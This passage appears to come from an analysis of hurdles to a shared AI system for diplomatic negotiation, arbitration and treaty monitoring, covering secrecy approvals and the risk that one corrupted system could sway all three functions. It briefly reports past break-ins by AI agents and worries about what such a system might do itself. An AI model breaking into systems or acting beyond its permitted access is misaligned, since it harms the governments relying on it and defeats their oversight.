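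Secrecy rules are another obstacle. Officials cannot put classified files into a system until their security agencies approve it, and a system that served both sides would need approval from both sides' agencies. Each agency would want to inspect the system closely, and what it learned could help it attack the system later. If one system handled negotiation, arbitration and monitoring, whoever corrupted it could influence all three. After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, ministries will also worry about what the system itself might do.

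Forethought's advice to begin with low stakes suits governments too, though diplomats have established routines and may resist new software even for small matters. The planned channel for AI incidents may be the easiest place to start, because neither government has said publicly who will run it or how.
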